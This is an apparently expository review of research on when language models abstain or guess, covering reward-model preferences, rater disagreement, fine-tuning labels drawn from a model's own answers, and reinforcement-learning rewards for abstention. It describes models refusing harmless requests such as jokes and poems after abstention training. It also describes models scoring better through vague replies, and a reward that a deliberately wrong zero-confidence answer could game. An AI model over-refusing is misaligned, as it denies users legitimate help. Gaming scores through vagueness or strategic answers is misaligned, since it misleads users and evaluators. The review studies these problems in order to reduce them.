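In a study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models favoured vague replies to 100 scientific questions much more often than people did, and their preferences differed from those of the majority of raters on more than half of the pairs. In one example, the specific reply explains that regular exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague one just lists benefits such as "supports health". These results don't fit the idea that reward models penalise hedges because they favour replies that commit to a claim.

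Unlike hedges, vague statements can sound entirely confident, but they also reduce the risk of being wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because they are hard to prove false. A model that doesn't know an answer could therefore score better by being vague than by admitting doubt, which would be worse for the user, who gets neither an answer nor a warning.

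The researchers rewrote rejected replies to make them vaguer and trained the reward models on these extra pairs. This reduced disagreement with people over vagueness by 22.8 percentage points.

### Comparisons without a clear preference

The audits treat each comparison as a reliable record of what people want. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that individual raters' choices conflicted in 39% of the pairs in one large dataset and 24% in another. Most conflicts involved matters such as length, format or an unclear request, but some came from refusals based on a model's ability. For example, one reply to the garbled sum "Three x 9 minus s3v3n" said it was impossible to evaluate, while another offered an interpretation.

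Developers often keep only the majority's choice, so the reward model's training data doesn't record such disagreements. When raters agreed, a reward model trained this way on one of the datasets scored the two replies 1.57 points apart on average. When some raters strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other, the difference was still 1.34. If raters split over an abstention because they disagree about whether the model should have known the answer, the reward model may therefore favour one reply almost as strongly as if they had all agreed.

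Majority voting can also enlarge a slight preference. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the plain reply over a hedged one, the majority of five will choose it 68% of the time, and the fitted gap will rise from 0.41 to 0.77 points. The gap less than doubles, so majority voting can't account for the OpenAssistant model's penalty of 5.89 points.

Some recorded choices may not express a preference. In *Position* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out that annotation tasks force people to answer even when they have no view. In opinion surveys, adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes the distribution of answers. The researchers also found that people who rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once often contradicted themselves. In one dataset, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 cases. One person rated the same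 exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100.

A rater may also have to choose between "I don't know" and an answer they can't check, and the dataset records that choice like any other. If raters chose at random in these cases, hedges would be equally common in the chosen and rejected texts, so the small difference Zhou and colleagues found could understate a real dislike of hedging. If they instead relied on a superficial cue, such as which reply sounds more helpful, their choices would add a consistent bias. Letting raters say they can't judge a pair would at least separate these cases from informed choices.

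### Votes on "I can't answer"

Zhou et al., Leng et al. and Fein et al. tested only replies that contained an answer, so their results cover hedges but don't show how a reward model scores a full abstention. An auditor could find out by having the reward model score a correct answer (*a*), "I don't know" (*b*) and a wrong answer (*c*) to the same question, then applying the earlier formula for the answering threshold, (*b* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*). If the scores were 4, −1 and 2, the threshold would be −1.5, and a language model would score best by guessing at every question.

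Chatbot Arena provides data on how people react to full abstentions. Users of the website see replies from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) used a trained classifier to sort the replies in 49,938 of these comparisons. Ordinary replies won 36% of the time. Replies that declined because of the model's limitations won 16%, or 13% when the other reply was an ordinary one. Ethical refusals won 8%.

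The category of limitations is broader than abstention. It covers both a model that lacks the information and one that can't look up today's gold price because it has no access to live data. The classifier is also imperfect, matching hand labels 88% of the time. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) found that language models are generally worse than individual human reviewers at matching the majority of reviewers on the reason for a refusal.

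A win rate of 13% doesn't necessarily reflect a bias against abstention, because voters should prefer the other model's answer when it is correct. A bias would show in the cases where the other answer was wrong, but Pasch's results don't separate them. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, which controlled correctness, people were more satisfied with false answers than with abstentions.

Replacing voters with AI judges may not help. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rated ethical refusals more favorably than users did, but not refusals based on a model's limitations.

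### Getting closer to cause

Questions that lead a model to decline also differ from other questions in ways that could affect the vote. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, notes that the Chatbot Arena study does not adjust for this and proposes a way to do so using stored conversations. Because models choose their words partly at random, the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes accepts a nearly identical one. Comparing what users do next in the two cases comes close to an experiment, provided the similar prompts don't differ in some other relevant way.

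Kireyev applied the method to requests that a moderation system had flagged as at least slightly risky. Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Sending another message does not necessarily mean that a user is satisfied, since Kireyev attributes one apparent increase to users repeatedly retrying a refused request.

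The same method could work for factual questions that a model sometimes answers and sometimes declines. Researchers would also have to check whether each answer is correct, so that they could compare users' reactions to abstentions, correct answers and wrong answers. The method would cover only these questions, since a question the model always declines provides no answers for comparison.

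## Fine-tuning experiments with labels drawn from the model's own answers

Raters can't see what a model knows, but a developer with an answer key can test it. The developer asks the model each training question, scores the replies automatically, and, based on the scores, writes either an answer or an abstention into the training example. These labels should remove the mismatch between the label writer's knowledge and the model's.

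### From ten replies to one label

Cheng and colleagues used the following procedure with TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions:

1. Put a question to the model ten times, letting it choose its words partly at random.
2. Count the replies that contain the stored correct answer.
3. Mark the question as known if the count reaches a cut-off, and as unknown otherwise.
4. For a known question, use one of the model's own correct replies as the training example. For an unknown one, use a fixed abstention that calls the question "beyond the scope of my knowledge".
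5. Train the model to imitate these examples.

They usually counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly ten times out of ten. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, the chance of ten right answers in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the procedure marks the question unknown about 65% of the time. A developer who ran it twice could easily get opposite labels for the same question. The table shows how often a question would count as known under four different rules.

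| How often the model is right | One reply, which must be right | At least one of ten right | At least five of ten right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 62% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 90% |

The cut-off also implies a threshold for answering. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, "unknown" is the more likely label for any question the model gets right less than about 93% of the time. A model that learned to abstain on all these questions would behave as if it lost about 14 points for each error. Under Yang and colleagues' one-in-ten rule, the threshold is about 7% and the implied penalty is less than 0.1 points.

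Automatic scoring also introduces errors. On TriviaQA, checking whether a reply contains the stored answer gives the same result as human judges about 90% of the time, and strict cut-offs magnify the mistakes. If the program rejected 5% of correct replies at random, a question that the model always got right would still fail the ten-out-of-ten rule 40% of the time. In practice, the mistakes probably cluster on answers with several common wordings, so they would affect fewer questions but mislabel those more consistently.

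### Labels from a single reply

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, asked the model each question once. In their main version, they kept the correct answer in every training example and added "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. This teaches the model to hedge, but it also trains the model to give answers it didn't know. In another version, they replaced the answers to the questions the model had gotten wrong with abstentions.

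They trained this version on half the subjects in two datasets and tested it on both halves. ParaRel has questions with short factual answers, such as a person's citizenship, and MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions. The table gives results per 100 questions for the largest model (13 billion parameters), calculated from the paper's accuracy and answer rates.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning: right / wrong | With abstention labels: right / wrong | Original model's accuracy where the trained model answered | Original model's accuracy where it abstained |
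|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects | 67 / 33 | 38 / 6 | 79% | 12% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 42 / 58 | 23 / 7 | 69% | 20% |
| MMLU, same subjects | 43 / 57 | 24 / 18 | 56% | 31% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 51 / 49 | 33 / 16 | 63% | 34% |

The model made far fewer errors but also gave far fewer correct answers. On familiar ParaRel subjects, it gave 28 fewer correct answers and made 28 fewer errors, so with a 1-point penalty for each error it would score about the same as the ordinary model. A heavier penalty would favour abstaining.

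The last two columns show that the trained model mostly declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. The original model would have been right on only 12% of the declined questions on familiar ParaRel subjects, and on 31% of those on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would get 25%. If a question counts as "known" when the original model answered it correctly, the honesty score of Yang and colleagues would be 84% on familiar ParaRel subjects, 73% on new ones, and 62% and 65% on MMLU, compared with 50% for abstaining at random.

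Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on questions with false premises or invented concepts, and it declined at least 99% of them. But these tests contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

Some of the abstentions were untrue. The researchers used 16 phrases for abstaining, including "It is impossible to know" and "There is no right answer". One trained model replied that it was impossible to know where Hippolyte Le Bas died, but he died in Paris. "I don't know" would have described the model's ignorance without making a false claim about the question.

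### A stricter cut-off, with and without preference pairs

Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on labels for about 79,000 questions and tested it on 11,313 others. The original model answered 45% of the test questions correctly in all ten attempts.

| Method | Correct answers per 100 questions | Correct abstentions per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| A model that follows the labels perfectly | 45.1 | 55.0 |
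| No training, only an instruction to admit ignorance | 37.4 | 29.6 |
| Behaviour cloning | 28.6 | 46.2 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Choosing the best of ten replies with a reward model | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with the same reward model | 35.9 | 40.6 |

Behaviour cloning produced the most correct abstentions of these methods, but the model also declined 43% of the questions marked known. The full loss of correct answers is larger than the drop from 45.1 to 28.6, because 45.1 leaves out questions that the original model usually but not always got right. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) had the same model answer the same test questions once each, and it got 54.0% right.

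Training on preference pairs recovered most of the lost answers. Cheng and colleagues first trained the model to imitate abstention on half the data, then sampled its replies to the other half to build the pairs. They ranked a correct answer above an abstention when the model knew the answer, and an abstention above a wrong answer when it didn't. Human raters couldn't reliably make the pairs for questions the model knew.

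Direct preference optimisation trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. It gave 10.7 more correct answers per 100 questions than behaviour cloning, but 7.6 fewer correct abstentions. Using a reward model fitted to the pairs to choose the best of ten replies worked about as well. Compared with the untrained model given only an instruction, this selection method produced 11 more correct abstentions and one more correct answer.

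The researchers also trained a model that let users request more or less abstention without retraining. They combined labels from ten cut-offs and put a number before each question, with low numbers for strict cut-offs and high numbers for lenient ones.

The results on other datasets are less impressive than they look. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, behaviour cloning raised correct abstentions from the 41.7 per 100 questions achieved with the instruction alone to 54.0, and lowered correct answers from 19.8 to 15.9, so the total rose from 61.5 to 69.9. But 75.4% of these questions were unknown to the original model, so a model that always abstained would have scored 75.4, more than any of the trained models. On questions about invented creatures and objects, the model already abstained 91.7% of the time with the instruction alone, and cloning raised this to 98.0%.

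### The same number of abstentions in different places

More correct abstentions could simply result from more abstentions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this by changing where the abstentions appeared in the training data. They asked Llama 2 7B each TriviaQA question 12 times and used the number of wrong replies to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then trained three models:

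- One learned the correct answer to every question.
- One learned the correct answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones.
- One learned "I don't know" equally often, but on questions chosen without regard to familiarity.

As test questions became less familiar, the model trained only on answers gave more wrong answers, while the model trained with matched abstentions said "I don't know" more often. Training the control model on abstentions made it abstain more often, but at much the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions. This is good evidence that labels must match what a model knows for it to learn when to abstain.

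Kang and colleagues explain this with what they call an intelligent "blind guess". A model can't learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions easily, but it can lower its training loss by learning what their answers usually look like. The best reply that ignores the question is the distribution

P* = argmin over P of Σᵢ loss(P, *s*ᵢ),

where the sum covers the unfamiliar training examples and *s*ᵢ is the target for example *i*. In behaviour cloning, P* is simply the mix of target replies in those examples. If they are all "I don't know", the model will say so when a new question is unfamiliar.

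To check that this is not specific to abstention, the researchers trained a model on multiple-choice questions where the answers to the unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, its predictions moved toward an even split between B and C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

### Labels borrowed from another model

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the labels have to come from the model being trained. They trained Llama 2 7B on labels made by testing two models of similar size, Mistral 7B and Baichuan 2 7B, but always judged its abstentions by whether Llama itself had been able to answer the questions correctly.

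| Source of the labels | Share of unknown questions declined | Share of known questions declined | Honesty score | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 84% | 43% | 71% | 0.80 |
| Mistral | 92% | 61% | 65% | 0.79 |
| Baichuan | 97% | 81% | 58% | 0.75 |

Llama's honesty score was highest with its own labels, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that labels specific to the model are necessary. However, the borrowed label sets also marked more questions as unknown, which made the trained models decline more questions of both kinds, known and unknown. The last column uses a standard formula from signal detection theory to try to remove this effect. The formula assumes that a model's internal evidence for knowing an answer follows two bell curves of equal width, one for known questions and one for unknown ones. By this estimate, Llama learned to separate the two kinds of question almost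 as well from Mistral's labels as from its own, and somewhat less well from Baichuan's.

This fits the earlier finding that models tend to get the same factual questions right. When Zhang and colleagues put their training questions to GPT-3.5, its answers varied more on questions the smaller model had got wrong in 13 of 15 combinations of dataset and model. A borrowed label therefore carries much of the same information as one drawn from the model's own answers, mainly about how hard the question is. A fairer test would adjust the borrowed sets to contain as many abstentions as the model's own set.

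Kang and colleagues trained two reward models, both based on Llama 2 7B, to predict an automatic fact-checker's score for biographies and plot summaries. They trained one on Llama's own replies and the other on GPT-3.5's replies to the same prompts. The score added 2 points for each correct fact and subtracted 3 for each wrong one.

GPT-3.5 often states correct facts that Llama lacks, so the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's replies scored unfamiliar claims much too high. Llama's own replies about unfamiliar subjects are mostly wrong, so the reward model trained on them learned to score such claims low. After reinforcement learning with the reward model trained on Llama's replies, 64% of the claims in biographies and 80% of those in plot summaries were true. The figures were 53% and 54% with the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's replies, and 47% and 45% with behaviour cloning alone.

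The benefit came from leaving out false details, while the number of true facts stayed about the same. When asked about the television programme *Sam and Friends*, the cloned model invented a small yellow dog and its owner. The model trained with Llama-based rewards wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shared knowledge, though, because the reward model trained on Llama's replies had also been trained on text much like the text it later scored.

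### Removing single claims from long answers

A long answer can mix facts that a model has with facts it lacks, so one label for the whole answer is too crude. *Stick to What You Know* describes Recall Rewrite, which labels each claim separately. The researchers applied it to 3,468 prompts and replies from crowdsourced conversations. GPT-5 mini split each reply into claims and wrote five questions about every claim that required knowledge. The model to be trained then answered each question twice.

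A claim counted as known if the model's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. GPT-5 mini then removed the unknown claims from the reply, or replaced the whole reply with an abstention if it judged that too little remained. For Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, 79% of the claims that required knowledge counted as known, and 302 replies became abstentions.

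The researchers asked the trained models for 500 biographies. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen declined 4 of them, and 36% of its claims were true. With Recall Rewrite, it declined 252 and 56% of its claims were true, but the number of true claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. On 500 people, places and products from more varied fields, Qwen declined 2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 55 with Recall Rewrite. The share of true claims rose from 77% to 84%, while their number fell from 8,059 to 6,157.

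Most of the abstentions were justified. The ordinary model attempted 248 of the 252 biographies that the fine-tuned model declined to write. In 224 of these, fewer than 40% of the claims were true, and only one, about the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, reached 70%. The fine-tuned model did worse on the varied topics, where 8 of its 55 abstentions replaced answers that would have been at least 70% true. In one of these, about the blood thinner Lovenox, all 21 of the ordinary model's claims were correct.

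In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the prompts and the numbers of answers (1,777) and abstentions (302) the same, but varied which claims the answers contained. When all the claims that required knowledge were known to the model, it declined 214 biographies. When half were known it declined 13, and when none were known it declined 4. So the abstention examples had little effect on biographies unless the other examples also stayed within the model's knowledge. The answers with only unknown claims were shorter, averaging 12.6 claims instead of 16.5, which may account for some of the difference.

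The researchers also used three balanced sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, where a model that always abstained would be right half the time. With Recall Rewrite, Qwen declined to discuss 66% of invented concepts, up from 44%, but it also declined about 27% of the answerable questions, up from about 12%. Accuracy on this set rose from 66% to 70%. It rose from 63% to 66% on questions with invented nouns and fell from 73% to 71% on questions with false premises. On these sets, then, the method mostly made Qwen abstain more often and only slightly improved its choice of when to abstain.

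Qwen also abstained on some tasks that require little or no factual knowledge. It declined 30 of the 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, mostly requests for jokes, poems and riddles. Its training data contained similar mistakes. GPT-5 mini had replaced the reply to "Tell me a funny joke!" with an abstention. It had done the same with the reply to a simple logic puzzle about pizza, even though it had removed no claims from that reply.

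### Lucky guesses and awkward questions

An answer key shows whether a reply is right, but not whether the model knew the answer or guessed. If the label is based on one reply to a question with four options, a model that guesses at random will have the question labelled "known" 25% of the time. If each guess is independent, the chance of ten right replies in a row is about one in a million. But a model may always choose the same option when it is unsure, in which case ten replies provide no more information than one, and the chance of a false "known" label is still 25%.

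The wording of a question can also change a claim's label. In *Stick to What You Know*, one claim was that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions about it asked for both the city and the year. Qwen gave the right year in nine of ten answers but named the wrong city in three, so the claim counted as unknown. An almost identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, counted as known.

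Such cases were fairly common. Of the 8,199 claims that the researchers removed for Qwen, 19% drew no contradicting answers. For these claims, too few answers counted as support, sometimes because they were correct but less specific than the claim. The share of claims counted as known for the same model varied widely with the cut-offs. Among claims that required knowledge, only 54% counted as known under stricter rules about supporting answers, compared with 85% when there was no limit on contradictions.

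### Facts the model has but doesn't give

A model may also store a fact that repeated questioning never brings out, as Gekhman and colleagues found with the Volvo B58. A label based on ten replies would mark such a question as unknown, which suits the user but misrepresents what the network contains. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which *Stick to What You Know* cites, found that failure to recall facts limits models more than failure to store them. If a later version of a model could retrieve more of these facts, its earlier abstention training might lead it to decline questions it could now answer.

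Some errors are consistent and occur because the model misapplies a fact it has. Qwen answered ten times out of ten that dark matter makes up 27% of the matter in the universe. The correct figure is about 85%, and 27% is dark matter's share of all matter and energy. When asked which song contains the words "The sun is up, the sky is blue", Qwen always named "Beautiful Day" by U2 instead of "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, so the training reply to the song question became an abstention.

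This label protects the user but may be hard for the model to learn from. The model's ten answers agree as fully as they would on a question it answers correctly, so they don't indicate that it should abstain. It might memorise this one case or learn to abstain on song lyrics in general.

Zhang and colleagues tried a method that would treat such errors the opposite way. It needs no answer key and measures only how much ten answers to a question vary, using their entropy,

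*u* = −Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ,

where *p*ⱼ is the share of replies that give answer *j*. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.69. The researchers labelled the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure" and the rest "sure". Qwen's mistake about the Beatles would count as "sure".

Despite this weakness, models trained with the entropy labels were better at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones than models trained with the answer key in 8 of 12 comparisons. One possible reason is that the entropy labels follow a signal available inside the model, whereas an answer key also labels errors that come with no internal sign of uncertainty.

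### Similar questions with opposite labels

Zhu and colleagues blame over-abstention on two conflicts in the training data. One, which they call a static conflict, occurs when two questions produce nearly the same internal activity in the model but have opposite labels. Suppose a model gets one question about a rodeo hall of fame right and a very similar one wrong. Training then teaches it to answer the first and abstain on the second, and it may end up abstaining on both.

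To measure such conflicts, the researchers compared the model's activity for each unknown question with its activity for every known one. They counted a conflict if the closest match had a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means the two patterns point in the same direction. Conflicts were common when the labels depended only on correctness, but much rarer when the researchers kept only the known questions the model answered most consistently and the unknown ones it answered least consistently.

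Zhu and colleagues explain this with a mathematical argument that correctness can jump after a tiny change in the model's activity, whereas certainty changes smoothly. The argument is weak because, by their own formula, the probability of the correct answer also changes smoothly. The measured fall in conflicts is better evidence. Their selection also tends to leave out confident errors, such as the one about the Beatles, so the model no longer has to learn to abstain where its own answers give no sign that it should.

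### Labels that go out of date

The other conflict, which Zhu and colleagues call dynamic, arises because training changes the model while the labels stay fixed. The model may not know the answer to a question when the developer tests it but may have learned the answer halfway through training, and the example will still teach it to abstain.

To see how often this happens, the researchers briefly trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 questions it already answered correctly. They then retested it on the MMLU questions where it had originally given the correct option a probability below 0.5. The probability of the correct option rose on 69% of them.

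That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it includes even tiny increases that left the correct option unlikely. The probability rose on only 13% of the questions that started at 0.5 or above, so the training may partly have made the model's predictions less extreme. On TriviaQA, where success meant the share of ten replies that were right, only 12% of the questions that started below 0.5 improved. Some of those may have improved by chance, since a second set of ten replies can differ from the first even without training.

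Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, deals with both conflicts. After the brief training, it discards the unknown questions on which the model improved. It then selects the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown ones with the least consistent answers, and trains the original model on those. The table shows how many questions per 100 Llama 3 8B answered right and wrong. The model abstained on most of the rest.

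| Test | Original model, told to admit ignorance: right / wrong | Labels based on correctness alone: right / wrong | CRaFT: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50.0 / 17.0 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
| ARC, a new set of science questions | 65.3 / 14.4 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 |
| TriviaQA | 53.9 / 20.8 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| Natural Questions, also new | 31.1 / 38.6 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

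The researchers designed CRaFT to reduce over-abstention, but in seven of eight tests across two models it gave fewer correct answers than the simpler labels, and also fewer wrong ones. On MMLU, Llama 3 lost 10.6 correct answers and avoided 12.0 errors. If the extra abstentions had fallen at random among the questions it had been answering, it would have lost about 17 correct answers and avoided about 6 errors. The extra abstentions therefore fell on questions it would have answered wrongly much more often than chance would predict. If a correct answer earns one point, they improve the total score when the penalty for an error is more than about 0.9 points.

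Zhu and colleagues' own measure counts this as a clear improvement. It amounts to the earlier point system with a penalty equal to the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers, which is about 2 on MMLU. They wanted a new measure because other measures can reward errors. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024), which uses reinforcement learning to train models to decline questions they don't know the answer to, uses a score with this flaw. Per 100 questions, a model with 30 right and 20 wrong answers scores 0.550, while one with 30 right and 15 wrong scores 0.548.

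Neither kind of label transferred well to Natural Questions. With a 1-point penalty for errors, the original model with its instruction would score −7.5 per 100 questions, compared with −8.4 for the simpler labels and −8.5 for CRaFT. Fine-tuning itself seems to have caused much of the decline. When the researchers trained Llama 3 on ordinary answers without any abstentions and gave it the same instruction, it abstained about as often as the original, on roughly 30% of the questions, but its correct answers fell from 31.1 to 21.0 per 100. Studies that attribute every lost answer to over-abstention may therefore overstate it, since the model could have forgotten some of the facts.

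CRaFT's rehearsal can only estimate how the model will change, and the labels it produces stay fixed during later training. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring new replies throughout training, so the reward for a question changes as the model learns or forgets the answer.

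## Reinforcement learning experiments with an answer key

Reinforcement learning can keep up with a changing model, but it teaches abstention only if the scoring gives the model a reason to abstain. Ordinary grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule, whatever the model believes about the answer. In their example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point by guessing a date, while "I don't know" always scores 0.

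The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions may still favour an answer with invented facts over "I don't know".

Two OpenAI models show how this affects a ranking. The figures come from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
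| Right answers | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers | 26% | 75% |
| Abstentions | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it makes almost three times as many errors. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking. With a 1-point penalty, the newer model would score −4 per 100 questions and the older one −51. A model that always abstained would score 0, so even the newer model answers too often for that penalty.

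The newer model seems to abstain mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong. If it could answer about 24% of the questions correctly, as o4-mini can, and declined questions at random, it would give about 12 right answers per 100 questions instead of 22. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which part of the training caused the difference.

### Stating the penalty in the question

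Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because an error loses 9 points. When the penalty is hidden, whether a model that guesses more scores higher than one that abstains more depends on the penalty. Stating it lets one model do well under every penalty, by guessing when errors lose no points and abstaining more when they lose many. The researchers want established benchmarks to adopt this change, because developers will keep rewarding guesses if only a few specialised tests discourage them.

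Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran SimpleQA with and without a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the questions didn't mention scoring, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models (Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave the safeguard out. When the questions stated a 1-point penalty, the safeguard raised all four scores (GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question).

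The safeguard also raised scores slightly when the questions included a statement that errors carried no penalty, but for that condition the researchers had changed it to choose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard. Under a 1-point penalty, Grok's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models didn't adjust enough to penalties of 3 or 9 points. All four scored below 0 and would have done better by always abstaining.

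Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. A model could abstain sensibly when it is told the penalty for an error and still guess when it isn't.

### Three ways to reward abstention

Developers can also build these incentives into training. The experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the procedure from the rodeo example, which favours replies that score above their group's average. In the formulas, *p* is the model's chance of being right if it answers.

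The simplest design uses fixed rewards. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 0.5.

Another design pays more for abstaining on questions that the model usually gets wrong. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, derive a payment of 1 − 2*p* and keep the other two scores at 1 and −1. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, present a method called AWA-RL, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a basic payment of

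1 − *p*^γ

for an abstention. The "courage" factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the payment is simply 1 − *p*, and lower values make abstaining less attractive. The researchers added this factor because their model has to search Wikipedia before it can answer, and declining is much easier than searching.

A third design has no payment for abstention. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, require the model to state its confidence *q*, from 0 to 1, along with its answer. The reward in their method, RLCR, is

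*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model earns a point for being right and loses the squared error of its stated confidence.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly.

| Reward | Average score for answering | Score for abstaining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grading | 0.30 | 0 | Answer |
| TruthRL | −0.40 | 0 | Abstain |
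| TIAR's payment | −0.40 | 0.40 | Abstain |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Abstain |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | Answer |
| RLCR | 0.09 if it states 30% confidence, −0.27 if it states 90% | No separate score | Answer and state 30% |

With RLCR, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals *p*, the probability that the answer is correct. That maximum is *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be correct. If the reward contained only the squared error, the model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

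Some other scoring rules would bring this problem back. A common alternative to squared error is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, an honest model would average 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on the question above, worse than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that squared error avoids this because it has an upper limit, which the logarithm lacks.

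### Results with fixed payments

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows how many questions per 100 the model got right and wrong when it had to rely on memory. It abstained on the rest.

| Training | CRAG: right / wrong | Natural Questions: right / wrong | HotpotQA: right / wrong | MuSiQue: right / wrong |
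|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only instructions | 40.1 / 44.5 | 43.9 / 49.2 | 34.0 / 53.9 | 10.5 / 64.7 |
| Imitation with abstention labels | 25.8 / 39.5 | 25.9 / 42.5 | 23.2 / 26.7 | 4.5 / 25.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 42.8 / 57.2 | 47.4 / 52.6 | 40.2 / 59.8 | 16.4 / 83.6 |
| TruthRL | 38.7 / 16.3 | 43.8 / 30.9 | 33.2 / 18.9 | 8.2 / 16.0 |

On CRAG, the TruthRL model gave 4.1 fewer right answers and 40.9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. The latter never abstained there, so its right answers roughly show which questions Llama can answer. If the TruthRL model could answer the same questions, it declined about 10% of those and 71% of the ones it couldn't answer.

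On that assumption, the model's honesty score, as defined by Yang and colleagues, would be 81% on CRAG, 67% on Natural Questions, 75% on HotpotQA and 65% on MuSiQue. A score of 50% means that abstention is unrelated to knowledge, so the model learned something about where to abstain, and part of it carried over to new sets of questions. On MuSiQue it still gave more wrong answers than right ones, and would have scored higher under its own reward by always abstaining.

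The replies changed during training as the rodeo example predicts. Wei and colleagues separated groups of replies that contained a right answer from groups with only errors and abstentions. Abstentions became rarer in the first kind of group and more common in the second, although every abstention earned 0 points.

In a test where the model could consult retrieved documents, the researchers also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, which move the threshold to 0.25 and 0.75, respectively.

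| Payment for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they score all three models by right answers minus wrong ones, which counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would come out ahead, 51.6 to 49.2. The results show that the reward controls how often the model abstains, and the best reward depends on how much an error harms the user.

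### Measuring what raters can't see

TIAR and AWA-RL base the reward for an abstention on the model's success rate. The trainer measures this rate by checking repeated attempts against the answer key, as with labels drawn from a model's own answers, so the reward depends on information that no rater has. In the rodeo example, one model got all seven of its answers right and the other got only one of seven right. TIAR's formula gives the first model −1 point for abstaining and the second about 0.71.

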